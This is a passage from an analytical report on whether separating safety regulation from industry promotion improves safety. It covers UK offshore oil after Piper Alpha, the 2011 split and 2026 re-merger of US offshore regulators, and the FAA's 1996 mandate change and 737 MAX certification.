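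Deaths are easier to define. Four deaths in ten years, in a workforce that fell from about 33,700 in 2014/15 to 21,700 in 2021, is a rate of between 1 and 2 per 100,000 workers a year. Piper Alpha's 167 deaths alone, spread over ten years and about 30,000 workers, would be a rate of 56. But the count of four leaves out helicopter crashes, which is a serious omission. A 2009 crash off the Scottish coast killed 16 people travelling to or from work offshore, twice as many as died on installations in the decade to 2014/15.

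There has been no other disaster like Piper Alpha, but British offshore fields had been producing for 21 years when the platform exploded. If such disasters happened at random once every 21 years on average, there would be about a 20% chance of none between 1991 and 2025, even if neither the move nor the new rules had changed anything. That rate is a guess from a single event, and if the true rate was half as high, the chance of none would be about 45%.

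### Critics of the new regime

For his doctoral thesis, *Power, Ideology and the Regulation of Safety* (1999), the sociologist David Whyte interviewed offshore workers, managers and HSE inspectors. He concluded that the new system had failed to protect workers and that HSE had let it gradually deteriorate. He largely blamed an industry-wide cost-cutting campaign that began in 1993, the year the safety case rules took effect. If he is right, companies were spending heavily on safety cases while making everyday work on platforms more dangerous.

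Whyte relied on interviews and a Marxist theory of how the state serves business, so his study is better evidence of how people experienced the regime than of the level of risk. But injury reports may also understate the risk, because workers who fear for their jobs may not report injuries. In the 1991 debate, MPs said that contract workers were afraid to raise safety concerns in case someone marked their files "not required back" and they got no more work. Wakeham replied that nobody had given him evidence of this.

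Charles Woolfson, who studied the aftermath of Piper Alpha with John Foster and Matthias Beck, made a criticism more directly relevant to separation. He argued in Times Higher Education that the industry had in effect vetoed one set of rules after another in its negotiations with the regulator, and resisted any that set specific targets. He cited a confidential note of a meeting at which the energy minister, Tim Eggar, urged oil companies to look for offshore rules the government could remove. Eggar later took two oil-related directorships.

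By then the energy minister had no authority over offshore safety inspectors. If the note is accurate, moving the inspectors to another ministry didn't stop him from trying to weaken the rules. But it meant he had to work through the companies and colleagues in government, which perhaps made him less effective. HSE produced new rules anyway. Between accepting Cullen's report and March 1996, the government made four sets of offshore safety regulations (Hansard, 1996).

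The managers who complained to Aberdeen University feared that HSE was drifting back towards detailed instructions, especially in its 1995 regulations on fire and explosions, while Woolfson thought the industry had talked HSE out of precise requirements. Both could be partly right. Rules that set goals leave a regulator a lot to negotiate, and how strict they are depends on the skill and confidence of its staff, which an outsider can't judge from the text of the rules.

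### Norway's combined regulator

Norway kept promotion and safety regulation in one agency, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, until it created a separate safety authority in 2004. According to Dobson's account of the report, Cullen criticised the Department of Energy for having learned nothing from the directorate, with which it was in regular contact. The regulator he held up as an example was therefore a combined one. Norway had its own disaster in 1980, when the accommodation rig Alexander Kielland capsized and killed 123 people, but it had no other offshore accident on that scale in the 23 years before the split. This suggests a combined regulator can supervise oil companies competently. Still, the directorate was partly separated internally, since it answered to the oil ministry on production and to a different ministry on safety, and Norwegian trade unions were much stronger than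 British ones. British rules may also have contributed to Norway's record after 1992, since 15 of the 16 British operators in the Aberdeen survey said the safety case rules had benefited their operations abroad.

### The joint regulator and the latest figures

In 2015 HSE and the energy ministry formed a joint regulator for major offshore accidents to comply with the EU's 2013 directive. The directive covered oil spills as well as deaths, and the ministry's own inspectors regulated pollution in Britain. HSE still leads on worker safety. Its partner, the Offshore Petroleum Regulator for Environment and Decommissioning, is part of the energy ministry, while a separate body now licenses oil companies. The joint body, called the Offshore Major Accident Regulator since Britain left the EU, brought ministry staff back into accident prevention 24 years after the ministry lost its safety inspectors.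 This falls well short of restoring the 1981 arrangement, because the inspectors who judge risks to workers stayed in HSE.

The most recent figures are HSE's quarterly counts of oil and gas releases, which it describes as unvalidated. The 2023 figures are from its *Quarterly HCR Stats 2024 Q4* (2025) and the others from its *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026).

| Year | Minor | Significant | Major | Total |
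|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 21 | 0 | 85 |
| 2024 | 65 | 27 | 0 | 92 |
| 2025 | 48 | 19 | 0 | 67 |

The fall of 25 between 2024 and 2025 is probably more than chance, since a count of this size typically varies by about ten. Part of the fall may be because the industry is shrinking and has less equipment to leak. HSE stopped grading the severity of some releases in 2014 and changed its treatment of them again in 2015, so the split between minor and significant releases is not comparable with earlier years.

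Injury and inspection figures are less encouraging. The industry body OEUK reported in *Health & Safety* that injury rates rose in 2024, although there had been no major release for five years. Nobody died on an installation that year. But inspectors rated 30% of the topics they assessed as poor, very poor or unacceptable and raised 616 cases of non-compliance, according to a summary of HSE's figures by the training company Astutis. Maintenance and the control of dangerous work had the most problems.

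These are the same kinds of failure that started the fire on Piper Alpha. In 2018 HSE said that some operators had come "perilously close to disaster" in recent years, according to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*. Inspectors were still finding serious failings in December 2025, when HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) named isolation failures as one of the main causes of releases. Isolation means sealing off a section of pipe or a pump so that people can work on it without fuel escaping.

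HSE now also describes its offshore inspections as part of a strategy carried out "while supporting businesses to grow", in a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. This support for growth is much weaker than the Department of Energy's interest in oil production. HSE doesn't issue licences or collect oil revenue, and according to the same statement, it inspects the most dangerous installations and the worst operators more often and in more depth.

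## The US offshore industry: split in 2011, merged again in 2026

Britain moved its offshore inspectors to a different ministry, but the United States kept its own in the Interior Department, which also leases the seabed to oil companies. In October 2011 the department gave its inspectors their own safety bureau, but they still answered to the same Interior secretary as the leasing staff. The department merged the safety and leasing bureaus again in July 2026. The American case therefore shows how a split can affect inspection and enforcement when the same politicians stay in charge.

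### The Minerals Management Service and its three jobs

From 1982 the Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased seabed to oil and gas companies, collected the money they owed and regulated the safety of their drilling. Around 2010 the Interior Department collected about \$13 billion a year from companies that used public land and seabed, according to *Oil and Gas Management* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

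MMS had a bad reputation before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In 2008 Interior's inspector general reported that some royalty staff in Colorado had accepted gifts from oil companies and partied with their employees. Carrigan found that agencies that combine regulation with other work score worse, but doubts that the pursuit of revenue corrupted MMS's safety work. The royalty staff worked in a separate division, so the scandal is weak evidence about the people who inspected rigs.

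Carrigan thinks the stronger pressure came from elected politicians of both parties who wanted more drilling. In 1995, for example, Congress waived royalties on some deepwater oil to encourage drilling. If Carrigan is right, moving the royalty collectors out of MMS would not have made drilling safer, and a separate safety bureau in the same department would have faced the same political pressure.

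His argument is weaker for leasing, because the leasing and safety staff were in the same part of MMS. In May 2010 the inspector general reported that some inspectors in Louisiana had accepted gifts, such as tickets to sports events, from companies they inspected. This looks more like regulatory capture than goal ambiguity, and inspectors in a separate safety bureau could accept gifts too.

### A split ordered before the investigations

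The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on 20 April 2010. On 19 May, while the well was still leaking, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered his department to break up the Minerals Management Service. The department wanted to end the conflict of interest between regulating drilling and collecting revenue from it, so it moved the royalty staff out first. An interim bureau handled both leasing and safety until 1 October 2011. The department then divided it into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which approved drilling permits, inspected rigs and platforms, and wrote the safety rules.

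The investigators reported after Salazar had made his decision. In September 2010 a board of Interior officials found that MMS's emphasis on developing oil and gas might have overridden its duty to protect the environment. In January 2011 President Obama's commission on the spill went further, concluding that combining leasing and safety had led "inevitably to internal tensions and a confusion of goals" (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*). "Inevitably" is a strong word for a conclusion about one agency, especially since Norway's combined regulator had supervised its oil companies competently for decades.

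In its 2026 merger order, the Department of the Interior cited the same reviews to argue that the disaster's root causes were mainly operational failures by companies, not defects in how MMS was organised. Companies did make the mistakes that caused the blowout, but a regulator is there to make such mistakes less likely, so defects in how MMS was organised could also have contributed.

### New rules and inspectors came before the new bureau

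The interim bureau, which was still a combined regulator, made most of the early changes. In October 2010 it issued stricter rules on well casing, cementing and blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. It also finalized the long-delayed rule on safety management systems that month. The department halted most deepwater drilling for several months, and Congress later raised the inspection fees that companies pay.

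The number of inspectors also began to rise before the split was complete. MMS and its successor had an average of 77 inspectors in 2010, 103 in 2011 and 135 in 2013, according to BSEE (2025). Enforcement on rigs had toughened by then too. Inspectors recorded 15 violations for every 100 visits to drilling rigs and other well operations in 2010, 29 in 2011 and 23 in 2012, the safety bureau's first full year.

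Supporters of the split could reply that everyone in the interim bureau knew the separation was coming, so managers may already have been acting like independent regulators. But the disaster and the political reaction to it might have had the same effect without a split.

### Inspections and accidents before and after

The table uses BSEE's yearly data, which begin in 2010 because companies first had to report hours worked that year. The death figures come from BSEE's *Safety and Environmental Performance Trends for Industry Benchmarking* (2025) and exclude deaths in accidents that other agencies investigate, such as helicopter crashes. A loss of well control means that oil, gas or other fluid flows from a well when it shouldn't, as happened on the Deepwater Horizon.

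| Measure | 2010–11 | 2012–15 | 2016–19 | 2020–23 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors (average) | 90 | 129 | 140 | 132 | 126 |
| Inspection visits a year | 4,610 | 5,021 | 4,314 | 3,499 | 3,409 |
| Visits per million hours worked | 42 | 43 | 60 | 55 | 49 |
| Violations recorded per 100 visits | 59 | 55 | 41 | 35 | 22 |
| Deaths per 100,000 full-time workers a year | 11.9 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
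| Injuries that kept someone from normal work, per 200,000 hours | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Losses of well control per 10 million drilling hours | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Oil spills over 50 barrels, per billion barrels produced | 9.2 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 0 |

The injury rates for 2020–22 leave out the Covid cases that some companies reported. Not every company filed a report in 2010, so actual hours worked that year were higher than reported, and the true rates based on hours should be somewhat lower.

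**Inspections.** The department employed over 40% more inspectors in the four years after the split than in 2010–11, but they made only about 9% more visits a year, and visits per hour worked offshore hardly changed. Inspectors may have been looking more carefully, which would answer Lord Cullen's complaint that British inspections were superficial. If so, they should have found more violations per visit, unless companies had also become more careful, but they found slightly fewer.

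About five years after the split, enforcement dropped. Recorded violations fell by 35% between 2016 and 2017, from 2,461 to 1,592, although BSEE had two more inspectors and made only 8% fewer visits. President Trump, who wanted more offshore drilling, took office in January 2017. In 2019 BSEE also relaxed some of the well control rules it had issued in 2016. These changes suggest that a separate bureau in the same department will still follow a new government's priorities.

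Politics doesn't explain the whole decline in recorded violations, though, because they fell by another 38% in 2024, under President Biden. There were no losses of well control that year, so companies may really have been complying better.

Eleven of the 13 deaths in 2010–11 were on the Deepwater Horizon. Without them, the death rate would have been 1.8, lower than in any later period in the table. So the rate fell from 11.9 to 2.5 only because no similar disaster followed.

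Older counts are better evidence that something improved. *OCS Incidents/Spills by Category* (2007) lists 45 deaths in 1996–2000, or nine a year, on the outer continental shelf (OCS), the seabed that the federal government controls. BSEE's *Incident Statistics and Summaries 1996-2012 ytd* (2012) lists 20 in 2007–09, or nearly seven a year. In 2012–14 there were six, or two a year. If the earlier decline of about 3% a year had continued, those three years would have had about 17 deaths, so the fall is too large to be due to chance alone.

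But the drop in deaths began before the safety bureau existed. Apart from the Deepwater Horizon deaths, there was one death in 2010 and two or three in 2011, depending on the count. The halt to drilling probably explains some of the drop, and fear and the new rules may explain more. Nobody can reliably adjust the deaths before 2010 for activity, and the 2008 figure includes people who died in a helicopter accident.

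**Losses of well control** are the closest precursor to another Deepwater Horizon, but the official counts conflict. BSEE's 2012 page lists 21 for 2007–09, while its *Offshore Incident Statistics*, which counts those years from October to September, lists 13. There were 15 in 2012–14. Depending on which earlier count is right, the number either fell by more than a quarter after the split or rose slightly.

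According to a statement published by the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, such incidents were as frequent five years after the disaster as before it. The statement listed eight for 2013 and seven for 2014, but BSEE's later table lists seven and four. BSEE revises its figures as it finishes investigations, which may explain the difference.

The later swings were much larger. In 2021–23 there were 14 losses of well control, about three times as many per drilling hour as in 2010–20, and then none in 2024 or 2025. The regulator's place in the department didn't change during those five years, so something else must have caused the swings, and neither period alone shows whether the separate regulator succeeded or failed.

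Fires and gas releases are frequent enough to track by number, but the reporting rules changed. Reported fires rose from 84 in 2019 to 160 in 2024, after BSEE told companies in 2019 that soot, charring, melting or a smell could be evidence of a reportable fire. The most serious fires seem to have become rarer. They fell from 9% of all fires in 2022 to 2% in 2024, which implies a drop from about 11 to about 3. Reported gas releases rose from 20 in 2019 to 73 in 2020 and 121 in 2024, probably for a similar reason.

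**Injuries.** The injury rate fell by about a quarter after the split. It was already falling in 2011 and kept falling at much the same pace until 2013, with no obvious change when BSEE opened. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) reports that experts don't think injury trends indicate the risk of a major blowout.

### Small fines before and after

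According to GAO, Interior imposed about \$18 million in civil penalties for offshore violations in the Gulf of Mexico between January 2000 and September 2011, an average of about \$1.5 million a year.

Individual penalties stayed modest under the separate bureau. Arena Offshore paid \$31,323 in January 2024 for a June 2020 violation in which someone had locked a pressure safety valve shut, which would stop it from releasing dangerous pressure (BSEE, 2025). Chevron paid \$142,497 in March 2025 for several violations connected with a June 2023 accident that injured someone, according to BSEE's *Civil Penalties Program* (2026).

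These examples alone don't show whether total penalties rose, but fines of this size, paid two to four years late, are unlikely to worry a large oil company. Congress limits the bureau's daily fines for a violation, so moving the inspectors could not have solved this problem.

### Old procedures in a new bureau

GAO's reviews examined how the new bureau worked, which accident figures don't measure. In 2012, GAO found that Interior's database had no correction date for about half of the violations inspectors had recorded since 2000, so the department often didn't know whether a company had fixed a dangerous fault. The department also had trouble hiring, training and keeping staff, and was poor at identifying the riskiest platforms.

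GAO pointed out that the leasing and safety bureaus had closely connected jobs, so after the split the department had to write agreements and procedures to define who did what. Defenders of combined regulators warn about this kind of extra work, though GAO judged the reorganisation too recent to evaluate.

GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that more than four years after BSEE was created, its investigators still relied on policies and procedures from before the disaster. These had no requirements for planning investigations, gathering evidence, or checking the quality of the work. BSEE also had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine, so similar violations could lead to different penalties. It had hired a consultant in 2012 to assess its oversight and again in 2013 to design better enforcement tools, but it had neither acted on the assessment nor used the tools.

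GAO also described a small separation within BSEE that managers undid. In 2011 BSEE made its regional environmental staff report to a division chief at headquarters, so that regional managers who dealt with oil companies every day couldn't push environmental problems aside. In February 2015 it put those staff back under the regional directors. GAO could not find a clear reason for the change in BSEE's planning documents. Separation within an agency is easy to reverse, because it takes only a manager's decision and few outsiders will notice.

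GAO reviewed the bureau again in 2017. It found that the bureau's leaders had started several projects to improve oversight, including inspections aimed at the riskiest facilities, but had made too little use of their experienced regional staff.

Like the NRC after Three Mile Island, BSEE could have had serious faults and still been better than its predecessor. It acted firmly after a platform explosion killed three workers in November 2012, citing four companies for 40 violations. But most of the faults GAO found had little to do with pressure from the leasing side. Missing data, outdated manuals and ignored consultants are signs of weak management, which a split does not fix and may worsen for a few years while managers are busy reorganising.

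The best evidence that the split changed something comes from Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years and was acting director of the leasing bureau early in the first Trump administration. He told Northey and Stevenson that before the split, the department's leaders usually discussed offshore safety only after an accident. Once safety had its own bureau, its head automatically had a seat at their regular meetings. Cruickshank called this a significant change but said a merged agency could give safety the same prominence if its leaders wanted to.

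His account supports the idea that separation makes objections harder to suppress. But a safety official at a meeting can only argue for a position, and the Interior secretary, who also has leasing targets to meet, still makes the decision.

### The argument for merging

The department announced the merger in April 2026, and the secretary, Doug Burgum, signed the order on 10 July. Trump's first Interior secretary, Ryan Zinke, had considered a merger in 2017. Under Biden, however, the department extended the separation in 2023 by moving responsibility for the safety of offshore wind farms from the leasing bureau to BSEE (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*).

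In the order, the department argued that two bureaus meant two sets of leaders, computer systems and support staff for closely related work. It did not estimate what this duplication cost. Erik Milito, president of the National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore companies, said in Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM* that two agencies administering the same law can produce inconsistent decisions and delays.

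These are reasonable complaints, but they are mostly about overheads and permits. The stronger argument for coordination is that safety engineers need the leasing staff's geological data. But the order notes that the two bureaus already had offices in the same cities, so their engineers could presumably talk to each other. It also gives no example of a safety decision that went wrong because one bureau lacked the other's data.

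James Noe, an industry lobbyist, told Northey and Stevenson that oil companies had not pushed for the merger and had never found the split especially objectionable, only unnecessary. If he is right, the merger isn't a case of capture, but it may still be a case of promotion, because the order's stated aims include advancing the administration's "energy dominance" priorities.

Critics fear that leasing will dominate the new Marine Minerals Administration. Juliette Kayyem, whom Obama appointed to coordinate the national response to the 2010 spill, argued that efficiency is the wrong standard for a safety regulator because friction helps protect people. Her argument is only partly convincing, because not every delay makes drilling safer. Waiting for an engineer to check a well design may prevent a blowout, but waiting because two computer systems can't exchange files does nothing for safety.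 The merger will be useful if it removes delays caused by incompatible systems, but harmful if it removes the time engineers need for their checks.

### Fewer staff and more to oversee

The merger came with much larger changes to staffing and funding. The two bureaus employed about 1,500 full-time staff under Biden and about 1,000 by April 2026, and the administration has proposed cutting that to 874, according to Northey and Stevenson. The administration's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would cut the merged agency's funding by 42% from the year before.

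Meanwhile, the agency's work is growing. A 2025 law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet over the coming years. The agency will also oversee seabed mining, which has never happened in American waters. It scheduled its first sale of mining leases, near American Samoa, for 19 November 2026, and an environmental law group immediately sued to stop it, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Sets Date for First Seabed Mining Lease Auction*. Cruickshank thinks the staff may cope for a while, because a lease sale creates little work for inspectors until companies decide to drill. The department could also reassign people who worked on offshore wind.

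The split gave little protection to safety officials who objected, as one incident shows. In autumn 2025, when BSEE was still a separate safety bureau, its top official in Alaska wrote in a public comment that cuts had left his office's staffing below sustainable levels. The administration put him on leave after the press reported the comment. His objection reached the public, as supporters of separation would hope, but he may have lost his position because of it.

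In a July 2026 letter, four Democratic members of Congress asked GAO to investigate the merger, including whether the department had set specific, measurable objectives for it and whether the new agency would have enough money and scientific expertise (Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, 2026). The order sets no target for accidents, inspections or permit times. It requires only that the new director report within a year on the steps taken to expand and modernise the inspection programme.

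The rules may also change. On its web page *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*, the Interior Department promised "No Regulatory Rollbacks" during the transition. In August 2026 it proposed loosening its 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic, and linked the proposal to the merger order. The proposal isn't final, and it affects only a small part of the industry. But if Interior changes more rules, it will be harder to tell what effect the merger had.

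### How the merger could become a test

The year before the merger provides a fairly good baseline. In 2025 there were no deaths and no losses of well control, and BSEE (2026) reports that injuries serious enough to keep someone from normal work fell by a third from 2024, over about the same number of hours worked. The blog Bud's Offshore Energy found that inspections held roughly steady while violations fell. The department was already losing staff, but the cuts had not yet made these figures worse. If accidents rise after 2026, the delayed effects of the cuts will be as plausible a cause as the merger.

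A useful test would need data that can distinguish between the two:

- **Gas releases**, counted under the same reporting rules as now. Companies reported 121 in both 2024 and 2025. Chance typically moves a count of that size by about 11, so a rise to 160 would stand out within a year.
- **Warnings and shutdowns**, counted separately. An inspector can issue a warning or make a company stop using equipment. Only a shutdown immediately costs the company production, so if the merged agency puts output first, shutdowns should fall more than warnings do. If it merely has too few inspectors, both should fall together.
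- **Drilling permits**, including how long approval takes and how often officials send an application back. GAO collected such figures for 2005–11. Faster approvals with as many corrections would support the case for merging, while faster approvals with fewer corrections would be a warning sign.
- **Staff**, divided into leasing and safety, with a record of which side senior managers came from. If cuts fall mainly on inspectors while leasing staff keep their jobs, a shortage of money can't be the whole explanation.
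- **A comparison with another country.** Britain publishes yearly counts of oil and gas releases, and its regulator did not merge in 2026. If releases rose in the Gulf but not in the North Sea, a worldwide cause such as a high oil price would be less likely.

The merged agency has made this harder. Its first yearly performance table, for 2025, leaves out the inspections, violations, deaths and losses of well control that BSEE's table for 2024 included. The agency said that combining these with companies' own reports had confused readers, and that most of the information is still elsewhere on its website. A researcher can probably reassemble it, but a member of Congress no longer has one table for comparing 2024 with 2027. Bud's Offshore Energy also complained that the agency once updated its incident tables within 30 days of the end of each quarter but had fallen more than a year behind.

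The test will also take time, because the director has until April 2027 to settle the agency's structure, so 2028 will be the first full calendar year under it.

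## US aviation: removing promotion from the law in 1996

In October 1996 Congress deleted some of the words that told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, to promote flying. Congress has never split the FAA, whereas the offshore regulator changed its structure twice. FAA staff kept the same jobs and offices after the 1996 change, so this case shows what a change of wording can do without structural separation.

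### The 1958 duties and the ValuJet crash

In the Los Angeles Times article *The FAA has always been cozy with the aviation industry*, the historian Stephen Mihm traces the FAA's double role as promoter and regulator to a 1926 law meant mainly to encourage air commerce. After a 1931 crash killed the football coach Knute Rockne, reformers called for separating the two roles. In 1940 President Roosevelt gave rule-writing and accident investigation to one body and enforcement to another. But the enforcers answered to the Department of Commerce, which represented the industry's interests.

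The Federal Aviation Act (U.S. Congress, 1958) brought rule-writing and enforcement together in the agency that became the FAA. Its list of the Administrator's duties didn't put safety first. The Act required him to regulate air commerce so as to "best promote its development and safety", and to consider "the promotion, encouragement, and development of civil aeronautics" as being in the public interest.

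On 11 May 1996 a fire broke out in the cargo hold of ValuJet Flight 592, and the plane crashed into the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Months earlier, FAA staff had suggested that the agency consider reviewing the airline's right to fly, but ValuJet was still flying. The FAA had also declined to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in holds of that type, because it judged that the cost outweighed the benefit. That decision fits the theory that a promotional duty weakens safety regulation, but a regulator with no such duty might have weighed the costs and benefits the same way.

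### What Congress deleted

On 18 June 1996 the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, asked Congress to give the FAA a single primary mission, "safety and only safety" (Congressional Record (1996)). In October, Senator Olympia Snowe told the Senate that the bill would do this.

The changes that the U.S. Congress made that month, under the heading "Elimination of dual mandate", were much smaller:

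- It made safety and security the "highest priorities in air commerce".
- It told the Administrator to regulate air commerce to promote its safety, where the old text had said its "development and safety".
- It changed "promoting, encouraging, and developing" civil aeronautics to "encouraging and developing".
- In a separate section on the Administrator's duties, it added safety to the duty to encourage civil aeronautics. The House had wanted to delete the promotional language there, but the final law kept it.

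Congressional negotiators wrote in the conference report on the final text that they did not intend to require "any changes in the FAA's current organization or functions". They meant the provision to address "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict between promotion and safety. Mihm calls the result a cosmetic fix. That fairly describes what the negotiators intended, although putting safety first at least gave FAA staff a legal argument they could use against their managers.

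Congress later added promotional duties back. Section 40104 of the U.S. Code, *Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce* (2019), still requires the Administrator to encourage the development of civil aeronautics and, since 2003, the construction of extra capacity at congested airports. In October 2018 Congress told the transportation secretary, who oversees the FAA, to "vigorously defend approvals" of American aerospace products abroad. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed in Indonesia 24 days later.

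### Fatal accidents before and after 1996

The table shows fatal accidents involving US airlines per billion miles flown. The accident counts and mileage come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*.

| Years | Fatal accidents | Billion miles flown | Fatal accidents per billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 17 | 1.1 | 15.0 |
| 1970 | 8 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
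| 1980 | 1 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| 1985 | 7 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 1990–96 | 27 | 37.1 | 0.7 |
| 1997–99 | 7 | 20.2 | 0.3 |

The rate varies a lot from year to year, but the drop of about 90% between 1960 and 1975 is too large to be due to chance. It happened while the law still required the FAA to promote aviation, so that duty did not prevent the improvement. Some of the drop came from better technology, since airlines were replacing propeller planes with more reliable jets.

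The improvement then stalled. According to *Accidents, Fatalities, and Rates, 1975-1996*, an FAA table, scheduled airlines had about 4.4 fatal accidents per 10 million hours flown in 1975–80 and 4.3 in 1986–91, so the later fall can't simply be the old trend continuing.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, has compared two longer periods. Airlines had 71 fatal accidents in 1983–2000 and 23 in 2001–17, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. They flew 225 million hours in the first period and 310 million in the second, according to AVweb's *NTSB*. Fatal accidents per 10 million hours therefore fell by about three-quarters, from 3.2 to 0.7, even though the second count includes the four planes hijacked on 11 September 2001.

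If the 1990–96 rate had continued, there would have been about 15 fatal accidents in 1997–99 instead of seven. Chance alone would produce a count that low only about 2% of the time. But three years is a short period, and it followed a bad year that had frightened the airlines and the FAA. In 1997 the FAA also began to hold many small commuter airlines to the rules for large ones and count them in the same statistics. Commuter flights had been more dangerous, so including them probably made the later figures look worse.

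Even if the improvement was real, it's hard to attribute to the new wording, because the same law made practical safety changes. It let the FAA keep safety information confidential if airlines volunteered it, required airlines to check pilots' records with previous employers, and directed the FAA to build a computer system for deciding which airlines to inspect most closely. According to Senator John Kerry, the bill gave the FAA \$9.54 billion for 1997, about 17% more than the year before. In 1998 the FAA also ordered airlines to fit smoke detectors and fire suppression in the type of cargo hold that had burned on the ValuJet plane.

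### The joint safety programme

The main alternative explanation for the improvement is a programme that the FAA and the industry ran together. In February 1997 a commission led by Vice President Al Gore set a goal of cutting the fatal airline accident rate by 80% within ten years. The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions then formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which began work within about a year.

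The team studied past accidents to find the most common causes of death, such as pilots flying a working plane into a mountain. It estimated how much each possible remedy would reduce the risk and chose the most useful ones. Airlines then voluntarily adopted many of them, including equipment that warns pilots about terrain ahead and better training in recovering control of a plane. The FAA says the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and credits the team's work along with new aircraft, new rules and other activities.

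The FAA is partly judging its own work here, and the 83% doesn't separate the effect of the team's remedies from other causes. Flying also became safer in countries that had no such team. Worldwide, 2017 was the safest year on record, with 12.2 deaths per billion passengers on scheduled flights, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021). Better aircraft probably explain part of the improvement everywhere.

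Still, the team's remedies targeted particular kinds of accident, so they are a more convincing cause than the deletion of "promoting" from a statute. The team worked because companies gave the regulator information they could have withheld. Defenders of combined regulators could fairly cite it as an example of how a close relationship with industry can improve safety, though the FAA's close relationship with Boeing had much worse results.

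### How the FAA uses manufacturers' employees

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer must show that the design meets the safety rules and the FAA must find that it does. The FAA can delegate this finding to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the company pays them.

The FAA and its predecessors have delegated some of their work for about a century, partly because they have had too much to do. Between 2013 and 2017, the FAA's certification staff approved more than 4,000 modifications to existing aircraft designs, as well as new designs and parts. Another reason is that manufacturers' engineers often know more about the newest technology than the FAA's engineers do.

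Under the older system, FAA engineers directly supervised individual employees of the manufacturer who acted on the agency's behalf. In the 2000s the FAA moved to Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a company selects and manages a unit of these employees and the FAA mainly checks how well the unit works. Boeing received this authorization in 2009. By 2021 the FAA had only 25 engineers and technical project managers in Seattle to oversee about 1,500 such engineers at Boeing, according to the Senate committee's report.

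The FAA expanded delegation after Congress told it in 1996 to make safety the highest priority. In 2018, Congress passed a law directing the FAA to reduce delays, in part by using delegation fully (Elias 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). The 1996 wording does not seem to have made the FAA keep more distance from manufacturers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of a plane that the FAA had first approved in 1967. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor. When that sensor failed on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

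Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the 737 MAX crashes for 18 months. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), they blamed Boeing's engineering and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which they called a result of regulatory capture.

Investigators saw a conflict of interest in letting Boeing employees represent the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but investigators found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the FAA's representatives at the company who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

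The House staff also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own experts. In one case, FAA specialists wanted the 737 MAX's rudder cables better protected in case an engine broke apart, but managers accepted Boeing's argument that the change was impractical. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix MCAS. The FAA warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. FAA officials made that decision themselves, so delegation can't explain it.

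The evidence for capture is fairly strong, but it doesn't show that the FAA's remaining promotional duties were to blame. An agency with 25 people to oversee 1,500 would depend on Boeing whatever its legal duties were. A lack of information was also part of the problem. In 2019, a team from NASA and the regulators of ten countries or regions concluded that the FAA would probably have examined MCAS more closely if its technical staff had fully understood it.

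The transportation secretary, Elaine Chao, had meanwhile appointed a panel of aviation and safety experts, the Special Committee to review the Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Certification Process. In January 2020 the committee reported that the process was effective and had contributed to "the world's safest aviation system". The FAA had initially kept direct control of 58 of the 93 parts of the plan for certifying the 737 MAX and let Boeing manage the other 35. Experts told the committee that treating the plane as a completely new design would not have made it safer.

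The committee recommended keeping delegation and improving it. It also wanted the FAA to examine more carefully how changes to an old design affect the rest of the plane, and so accepted part of the critics' case. But its approach was "collaborative, not investigatory", and finding fault was not part of its mandate, so it was less likely than the House staff to uncover pressure on engineers. The initial share of 35 plans out of 93 is a poor measure of how much the FAA delegated, because the division changed over the five-year project.

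The committee's main safety statistic is misleading too. It reported that deaths per 100 million airline passengers in the United States fell from 80.9 in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. But 1996 was an unusually deadly year, with 380 deaths. Only one person died in 1998, so the rate would not have fallen if measured from that year. The statistic also covers only US airlines, so it leaves out the 346 people who died on foreign airlines in a model of plane that the FAA had approved.

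### What the law of December 2020 changed

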